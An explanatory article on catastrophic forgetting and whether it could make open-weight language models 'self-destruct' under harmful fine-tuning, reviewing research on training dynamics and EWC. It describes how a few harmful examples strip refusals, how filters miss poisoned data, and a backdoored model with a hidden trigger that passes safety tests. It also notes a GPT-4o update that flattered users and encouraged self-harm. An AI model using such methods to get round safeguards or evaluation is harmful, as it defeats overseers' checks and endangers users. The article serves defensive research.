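# Turning catastrophic forgetting into a defense against harmful fine-tuning

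## Fine-tuning, safeguards and catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that lost the sums it had just learned, and most research since then has tried to prevent it. More recently, some AI safety researchers have tried to use it as a defense against harmful fine-tuning. Companies now publish capable language models as files that anyone can copy and retrain, and some people retrain them to remove the safeguards. If that retraining also destroyed the model's ability to reason, write and follow instructions, there would be little point in doing it. Researchers call such a model a self-destructing model. Whether anyone can build one depends on how training changes a network.

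### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that could come next. Today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

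Training needs a score for how badly the network is doing, and this score is the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

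$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

In this update rule, called gradient descent, θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. For example, a model might have a single parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. After enough steps w settles near 3, guided only by the loss on the current data.

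Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on much smaller collections to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the trained model using a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a company's customer service records. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning intended to make the model comply with harmful requests or acquire a harmful skill.

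Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a less demanding method that many people now use. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The network then uses W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, a matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they hold 98,304 numbers between them. Because Hu and colleagues also left many of GPT-3's matrices without a B and A, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

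Thinking Machines found that LoRA, despite its small size, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, though it learns less on very large datasets. Many more people can therefore retrain a large model, for whatever purpose, than could train one from scratch. LoRA also leaves the original weights intact, so subtracting BA restores the old model, including any skill lost while the adapter was attached.

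### Why further training removes refusals

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters as a downloadable file, and nobody can recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

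In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. They would still have to deal with the model's refusal training, which is stored in its parameters. But those parameters are neither separate from the rest of the model nor locked, so further gradient descent can undo the training.

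Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how few harmful examples it takes to undo a model's safety training. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Before fine-tuning, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat gave answers with the worst grade to 0.3% of the instructions. This rose to 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and 80% after a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, went from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost most of their refusals and not just memorized a few bad answers.

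Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. They suggest catastrophic forgetting of the safety training as one possible cause. Another is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training a model to answer everything makes it less likely to refuse. Their experiments do not separate the two.

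*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives somewhat more direct evidence of forgetting. They first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it to sort sentences by sentiment, with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in. The more harmful data there was, the higher the model's loss on the examples that had taught it to refuse. Its accuracy at sorting sentences hardly changed. This is awkward for a defender, because the model forgot the safeguard and kept the useful skill.

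These are old and fairly small models, but the weakness has persisted. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), which presents a defense for code-writing models, starts from the finding that limited harmful fine-tuning can substantially weaken a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a defense for open-weight models can only make harmful fine-tuning harder. That would still be useful if it made it much harder, but so far the added difficulty has been small. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, methods meant to make a model resist tampering fail within minutes when it is fine-tuned on dozens of examples.

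### Hosted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals even though the model's parameters never left OpenAI. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data, the provider trains a copy of the model on it, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's interface. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training method, can filter or change the data, and decides whether to deploy the resulting model.

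This gives the provider several chances to step in. It can screen the uploads, though screening did badly in tests that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023. OpenAI's own screening let through all hundred of their harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all of them, but it passed another dataset that contained nothing openly harmful, and fine-tuning on that dataset still removed most refusals.

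The provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. With a hundred of these added to the hundred harmful ones, the share of worst-grade answers fell from 91.8% to 23%, which is still more than ten times the original model's rate. Or the provider can test the finished model and decline to serve it if it fails, but Qi and colleagues showed that such tests can miss harmful behavior. They produced a model that gave worst-grade answers to only 4.2% of the plain test instructions, but to 63.3% of them when a hidden trigger phrase was present.

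According to Huang and colleagues, repeating the whole safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job costs too much and may damage the skill the customer paid for.

Hosted fine-tuning is a real threat, but a weaker one than fine-tuning of open-weight models, because the provider can improve its filters later and shut down a model that turns out to be harmful. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in all its defenses before release, and they have to work on someone else's computer, under whatever training that person chooses. A self-destructing model would be most useful in this setting.

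### Catastrophic forgetting and its measure

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, describe the basic mechanism in terms of two tasks. A network learns task A and then trains on task B alone. Some weights that matter for A change to serve B, and the network abruptly loses its skill at A. The usual measure is a subtraction:

forgetting = accuracy on the old task before the new training − accuracy on the old task after it

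If a network's score on the old task falls from 90% to 60%, it has a forgetting score of 30 percentage points. A negative forgetting score means the new training improved the old skill, which sometimes happens. For a language model, the "old task" can be anything from arithmetic to refusing harmful requests, so the amount of forgetting measured depends on which task is tested.

The 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen shows the measure at its most extreme. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard network of the time on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it knew them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2, without showing it the full set of ones again. During this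 second stage, they repeatedly tested it on the ones.

| Training trials on the twos | Correct on the ones | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 points |
| Up to 5 | 20% | 80 points |
| About 10 | 1% | 99 points |
| 15 | 0% | 100 points |

French compares the result with a 1959 study of human forgetting, in which people learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, and then new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones only gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also ran a version of that study on a network, and the old knowledge again collapsed.

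The one-parameter model from earlier shows why this can happen. It had settled at w = 3, where its loss was zero. If we then train it on a second task with the loss (w + 1)², gradient descent moves w to −1, which reduces the second task's loss to zero but raises the first task's loss to 16. The updates were computed without the first task's loss because its data was no longer available.

With one parameter, there is no good compromise. A real network has many more parameters, and lack of capacity is usually not the cause of forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that forgetting does not occur when examples of both tasks are mixed together during training, because the weights can adjust to both at once. So a setting that serves both tasks often exists, but training on B alone does not push the weights toward it. This also gives hope that forgetting can be prevented, for instance by holding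 the weights most important to the old task in place, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues went on to do.

A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some knowledge of it. Early studies counted an item as forgotten if any part of the network's output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, which is how quickly a network relearns the old material. Relearning was often very quick, so much of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights. According to French, later work found that some forgetting is more thorough than this. Similarly, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* cites evidence that a model that answers a harmful request instead of refusing may still represent the request internally as harmful. A defense that relies on forgetting gives little protection if an attacker can restore the lost skills with a little extra training.

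### Stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting reflects a trade-off in any system with a memory between stability, which is keeping old skills, and plasticity, which is being able to learn new ones. A network with every weight frozen forgets nothing but can't learn, while one whose weights can all change freely learns a new task quickly but may overwrite the old one. French traces the difficulty to networks storing everything in one shared set of weights. This sharing also lets them generalize to cases they have never seen, so it can't simply be removed. Some early remedies gave each item its own small part of the network. These reduced forgetting, but the networks often generalized less well.

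Researchers in continual learning, the study of how to train a network on one task after another, work on this problem, and nearly all of them treat forgetting as a fault to remove. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) reviews the field's methods, describes catastrophic forgetting as a major impediment to more general learning systems, and lists the balance between stability and plasticity among the unresolved problems.

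A developer about to release an open-weight model might want to use catastrophic forgetting as a defense. At present, an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm removes its refusals but keeps most of its useful capabilities. The developer would try to prepare the weights before release so that the attacker's training destroys those capabilities too.

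## What language models lose when they are fine-tuned

McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot all its old sums within 15 training trials. Language models rarely forget that thoroughly, but estimates of how much they forget vary widely. At the low end, *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on Qwen3-8B, which learned to write code in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, through a memory-saving version of LoRA. Its score fell by 2.6 percentage points on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), 1.5 points on grade-school math and 0.6 points on general coding. At the high end, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general capabilities, including following instructions and understanding languages other than English, by an average of 33.2 points. In supervised fine-tuning,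 a model learns to reproduce example answers from an outside source, usually people or another model.

Part of the gap probably comes from which abilities each team tested, and part from how it trained.

### Which abilities go first

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compares almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. It compares their answers question by question, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same average score. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the additional training and incorrectly afterward. It also subtracts the effect of lucky guesses, since a model that guessed at random on yes/no questions both times would seem to forget 25% of them.

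On this measure, most models forgot a small or moderate amount, which was less than the continual learning literature had suggested. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Models trained on small sets of worked reasoning problems forgot hardly anything. Harmful fine-tuning can also work with very little data, as the experiments with ten and a hundred examples showed, so it would probably leave most of a model's knowledge intact too.

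Some of the losses that Harmon and colleagues found may reflect changes in answer format rather than lost knowledge. After heavy training on code, some models put their answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the test required a letter.

Knowledge tests also miss many effects of fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on general data mixed with legal or medical data, and tracked 52 measures of their abilities and behavior. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. Supervised training on the legal mixture lowered the Llama models' scores by 4.3% for knowledge and skills, 16.6% for keeping track of a conversation and up to 29.4% for working in other languages. The Gemma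 models' answers became 39.3% shorter, though whether that counts as damage depends on the user. Harmon and colleagues mostly found less forgetting in larger models, but Thede and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found a similar split when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and bar exam questions. Scores dropped mostly on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a math solution or a refusal of a harmful request. Multiple-choice scores for knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable. Perhaps the model still has the knowledge and has only become worse at using it.

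### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the model keeps the underlying knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to a particular task.

To tell the two kinds of loss apart, the researchers needed facts that a model could not have learned elsewhere, so they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them (Task 0). Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were new to it (Task 1). Within the first 150 steps of training on Task 1, its accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

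To test recovery, Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model from various points in Task 1 on half of the Task 0 data for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not supply the missing answers. A model that had really lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

| Point in training | Accuracy on Task 0 | Accuracy after the recovery training |
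|---|---|---|
| End of Task 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 150 steps into Task 1 | about 10% | nearly 100% |
| End of Task 1 | about 20% | 96% |

By the end, the model seemed to have lost about 80 points, but only about four of those points reflected lost knowledge. The changes in the weights are consistent with this. The first 150 steps of Task 1 moved the weights along nearly the same directions as the Task 0 training had, so those steps seem to have mostly undone that training.

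Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and a little more fine-tuning can restore them. Zheng and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment with examples that contain nothing openly harmful. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten of them lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%.

The difference matters because a disturbed skill can be restored with little training. The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service may be able to repair a customer's model with a few refusal examples, but an attacker could restore the disturbed capabilities of a self-destructing model in the same way. A collapse in benchmark scores right after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that a defense works, unless someone has also tried and failed to repair the model.

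It is less clear how far these results apply to large models. The experiment with invented people was clean but artificial, and the recovery test used half of the old task's data, which is a lot. The refusal test needed only ten examples, but it covered one fairly old model and a skill that may be unusually easy to switch on and off.

If early training mostly disturbs old skills, it should be possible to protect them without relearning anything. Zheng and colleagues froze the layers nearest the input, which raised accuracy after a sequence of tasks from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that used no stored old data reached at most 22%. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) confirms that mixing in old data also greatly reduces forgetting.

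### Tokens that the new data never uses

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a good deal of forgetting to the model's output embeddings. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has an output embedding, a row of numbers that the model multiplies with its internal state to score that token as the next one. Han and colleagues repeatedly trained models on Korean text, freezing a different group of weights each time, to see which freeze prevented forgetting. In five of six models, freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network reduced forgetting by at most about 12%.

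The cause lies in how training treats tokens that never appear. For the output embedding w of a token t, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to token t, h is the internal state, and the bracket equals 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Many English tokens are never correct in Korean text, so every training step lowers their scores slightly.

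Under plain gradient descent, tiny gradients would cause tiny changes. Most language models train with a different optimizer, Adam, which scales each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradient. Leaving out a term that shrinks all weights slightly, the step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where m̂ is a running average of the gradient, √v̂ is its typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 5 × 10⁻⁸, in the same direction. Its step is then 83% of η, almost as large as that of a weight with a gradient a thousand times bigger. If ε is 10⁻⁴ instead, the step falls to 0.05% of η.

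Han and colleagues made this one change, and only for the output embeddings. They tested it on eight models from four families, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In seven of them, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting with no clear harm to learning. The eighth and smallest model collapsed at its normal learning rate, so they left it out of that range. Results varied between runs, and in one of the seven models, two of six runs benefited little.

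The effect depends on the new data. With Alpaca, the set of ordinary English instructions, the same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Alpaca has few unfamiliar tokens, and most of the forgetting moved into the body of the network, where the same weights hold old and new skills. Harmful training data in English would probably resemble Alpaca more than Korean text. A developer therefore can't expect an attacker to ruin a model by neglecting its vocabulary. Even where that could happen, the attacker chooses the optimizer's settings and could avoid it.

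After training, Han and colleagues tried to edit the drifted embeddings back, but this recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. This result does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, because Han and colleagues edited the weights directly and did not retrain the model on old material. The knowledge could still be there and come back quickly with a little training.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and LoRA

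In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using math, science questions and tool use as new tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings. With reinforcement learning, scores on older abilities hardly moved as the model improved at the new task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost a substantial part of their older abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across Llama and Qwen models.

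Both teams give the same explanation: reinforcement learning trains on-policy, which means on answers that the model itself produces. Such answers are already fairly likely under the old model, so learning from them changes it less. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model π₀ and the new model π:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

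The sum runs over the possible answers y to a question x. If the old model gave two answers a probability of 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

This divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot on everything else. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The distance that the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, depending on how distance was measured. That network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning when it was trained on supervised examples chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, so the training data mattered more than the algorithm.

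Joshi and colleagues dispute that a model has to learn on-policy to avoid forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons often used needlessly harsh settings, especially a high learning rate (the step size η). Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training in Llama-3.1-8B. When Joshi and colleagues repeated that case with different settings, the model did as well on the new task as with reinforcement learning and forgot essentially nothing.

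They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. For each method, they chose the settings that best balanced gain and loss.

| New task for Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised: points gained / lost | Self-distillation: points gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
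| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On chemistry, choosing the supervised settings only for the highest score on the new task would have gained another 2.2 points there and lost another 7.1 on old tasks. On the bar exam, self-distillation was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning, even with careful settings. It also worked with a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't the only way. This is discouraging for a self-destructing model, because the person who fine-tunes it has so much influence over how much it forgets.

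Another common method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, models trained this way lost about 2.4% to 2.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

In one of Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, LoRA reduced forgetting by 12.0% compared with full fine-tuning, but the model also learned 27.1% less. Much of that protection came from LoRA's default of leaving the output embeddings frozen. When the team also trained those embeddings at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold. Thede and colleagues found that larger LoRA matrices improved learning but also increased forgetting. LoRA seems mostly to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, which reduces both learning and forgetting.

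### Refusals are easier to lose than capabilities

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether models forget safety training especially easily. They used the base version of Llama-2 7B, with three safety datasets and three sets of science and common-sense questions, and cut all six datasets to the same size. For each of the nine pairs, they trained the model once with the safety data first and once with the questions first. In every pair, the model forgot more when safety came first. The averages below are over the three question sets.

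| Safety dataset | Safety points lost after training on questions | Question points lost after training on safety |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (answering without social bias) | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| ToxiGen (recognizing toxic statements) | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| SaFeRDialogues (replying well to criticism) | 2.8 | −0.2 |

None of these datasets tests refusals directly, and the small decline on the last one shows that some safety training is less fragile than the rest. Ung and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss explains part of the difference. After training on BBQ and ToxiGen, the loss rose more steeply as the weights moved, so the same amount of later training did more damage.

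Fine-tuning can also change how often models refuse requests. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully rose by an average of 5 percentage points, with almost no change in several models and a 14-point rise in Mixtral-8x7B. When the team instead trained the models to copy text from the same questions, the average hardly changed. Learning to reason through the problems, rather than seeing math text, seems to have weakened the refusals. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, preference training left knowledge largely intact but made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests. After supervised training, the Llama and Gemma models more often refused harmless prompts that were missing their question.

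A fine-tuned model's average refusal rate can make it look reasonably safe even when it has lost its safeguards on particular subjects. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual safety examples through fine-tuning. Models forgot roughly twice as many of them when 10% or 20% of the data was harmful as when none was. They forgot many of the same examples regardless of the amount of harmful data and which of three ordinary tasks it was mixed with. These examples often belonged to kinds that were rare in the safety training, and they were more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Ung and colleagues saw something similar with ToxiGen, where the model forgot most on statements about Muslims after fine-tuning on each of the three question sets.

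A self-destructing model must lose its capabilities before its refusals. Fine-tuning can break refusals first, but it can also destroy capabilities if it changes the model enough. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to Mistral and to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K under many settings. Safety and helpfulness both declined as the models moved away from their starting point, though less in the larger models. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. Most runs stayed below that level, so a self-destructing model would have to lose its capabilities at a much smaller divergence.

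## Gradients, important weights and elastic weight consolidation

Two training runs can teach a network the same new skill but damage its old ones by very different amounts, depending on which weights the training changes and how much the old skills rely on them. A short calculation makes this precise and leads to both elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known penalty for protecting old skills, and a condition that a self-destructing model would have to meet.

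### The damage from one training step

Take a network with parameters θ that already performs an old task, and train it for one step on a new task. The step moves the parameters to θ − ηg_new, where η is the step size and g_new is the gradient of the new task's loss. Close to θ, the old task's loss is roughly a slope plus a curve (a Taylor expansion), so it changes by about

$$L_{old}(\theta-\eta g_{new})-L_{old}(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,(g_{old}\cdot g_{new})+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{new}^{\top}H_{old}\,g_{new}$$

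The slope term, −η(g_old · g_new), multiplies the two tasks' gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the gradients point in roughly the same direction, and the step also lowers the old task's loss. If the sum is negative, interference occurs because the step raises the old task's loss.

In the curvature term, H_old is the Hessian of the old loss, a table with one row and one column for every weight. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight on its own, and the other entries show how the effects of each pair of weights combine. At a minimum of the old loss this term can't be negative, so every step raises the old loss unless it goes in a direction where that loss is flat.

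For example, suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and the old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Training on the old task has brought both weights to 0. The old loss has a curvature of 10 in a and 0.1 in b, so the old task is much more sensitive to changes in a. The new task's loss is ½(a + b − 1)², which is zero whenever a + b = 1.

At the start, the new gradient is (−1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 moves both weights to 0.1. The old gradient is zero, so the slope term is zero too. The curvature term is 0.005 × (10 + 0.1) = 0.0505, almost all of which comes from a.

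On the next step, the old gradient is (1, 0.01) instead of zero, and the new gradient is (−0.8, −0.8). The slope term therefore adds 0.081 to the old loss, and the curvature term adds 0.032. Both increases result from curvature, because the old gradient became nonzero only when the previous step moved along the curved old loss.

### Curvature at a well-trained solution

The same expansion works for a whole training run if δ stands for the total movement of the weights from the old solution θ*:

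$$L_{old}(\theta^*+\delta)-L_{old}(\theta^*)\;\approx\;g_{old}\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_{old}\,\delta$$

After training on the old task, g_old should be close to zero, because otherwise gradient descent could still lower the loss. That leaves the curvature term. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) use this to show that forgetting is at most half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared distance the weights move.

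Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the size of the old gradient in small networks that learned pairs of image-sorting tasks. In three setups, the network had learned the old task well, with average accuracy of 97% to 99%. The old gradient was only 2% to 7% as large as the new one when training on the new task began, and after 20 steps the slope term made up 10% to 35% of the estimated damage. In a fourth setup, the network had only partly learned the old task, with 78% accuracy. Its old gradient was 38% to 94% as large as the new one, and the slope term made up as much as 57% of the estimated damage.

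So the curvature term dominates if the model has learned the old task well. A released language model has been trained for a very long time, so the gradient of its overall training loss should be small. But the gradient for a single skill, such as arithmetic or refusing harmful requests, can still be large, because the gradients for different skills can cancel out in the total. The slope term may therefore still matter for that skill.

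Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the curvature estimate on language models with 60 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on computer code. The estimate was usually higher than the actual rise in the old loss. It was close when the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, but much too high when the learning rate was large or the model had had a lot of pretraining. At least for large changes, the formula is therefore better at explaining differences in forgetting between models than at giving the exact amount.

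The curvature at the old solution depends on how the developer originally trained the model. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how this affects forgetting by training a network on two digit-recognition tasks in turn. For each task, they used either settings that favor a flat minimum, such as switching off random units during training, or settings that do not. With the flat settings for both tasks, the forgetting score averaged 1.6. Using the other settings for only the second task raised it to 4.8, and using them for only the first task raised it to 12.5.

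Watts and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models. They pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that finds weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change chosen to raise it. When they fine-tuned one of these models, with 60 million parameters, on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well.

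This is somewhat encouraging for a defender, who wants the opposite result. Although the attacker decides how to train the model, the defender can choose the curvature at the point where that training starts.

### Two solutions to the same task

In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent moves a and b by the same amount, because the new task's gradient is the same for both. It ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the old loss is 1.26. But every point with a + b = 1 solves the new task perfectly, and most of the damage comes from moving a.

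Among the solutions with a + b = 1, the least damaging is the one where shifting movement from one weight to the other no longer lowers the old loss. This happens where 10a = 0.1b, at about (0.01, 0.99). The old loss there is 0.05, about 1/25 of its value after plain gradient descent.

The better solution is also farther from the starting point, at a distance of 0.99 instead of 0.71. A long move through flat directions can do less harm than a short one through steep directions, which helps explain why the distance that weights moved predicted forgetting fairly poorly in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

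Based on this idea, Bell and Lawrence (2022) propose measuring the curvature of the old loss along the new task's gradient in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*. They point out that this measure is not symmetric, so learning B after A may cause little forgetting even if learning A after B would cause a lot. That fits the results of Ung and colleagues, whose model forgot more when its safety training came first.

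### Elastic weight consolidation

Plain gradient descent on the new task takes no account of the old task's curvature. EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, adds an estimate of it. After training on the old task, the researcher records each weight's value θ*ᵢ and a number Fᵢ for how important that weight is. The new training then minimizes

$$L(\theta)=L_{new}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

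The penalty is the curvature term from the expansion, but with only the diagonal of the Hessian and with Fᵢ in place of the true curvature. It pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

In the example, F is 10 for a and 0.1 for b. The table compares EWC with a penalty that is equal on both weights, with its strength set so that both methods give the same a + b.

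| Method | a | b | a + b | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| EWC with λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Least damaging exact solution | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The new task requires a + b = 1. With λ = 0.1, EWC reaches 0.99, but with λ = 10 it reaches only 0.50.

*GAIN* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off for GPT-2 Large, an older language model, when it was trained on one subject area after another using LoRA with an EWC penalty. As λ increased, the model did better on the earlier areas but learned the new ones less well. Its performance on the earlier areas worsened by 3.3% at λ = 1,000, but improved by 5.3% at λ = 10,000 and by 11.7% at λ = 100,000.

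### Fisher information as a stand-in for curvature

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead use the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one entry per weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

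To estimate Fᵢ, we take an input x from the old task and draw an answer y using the model's own probabilities. We compute how fast the log probability of y changes as each weight changes, square each result, and average over many inputs. A weight has a high Fᵢ if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's answers.

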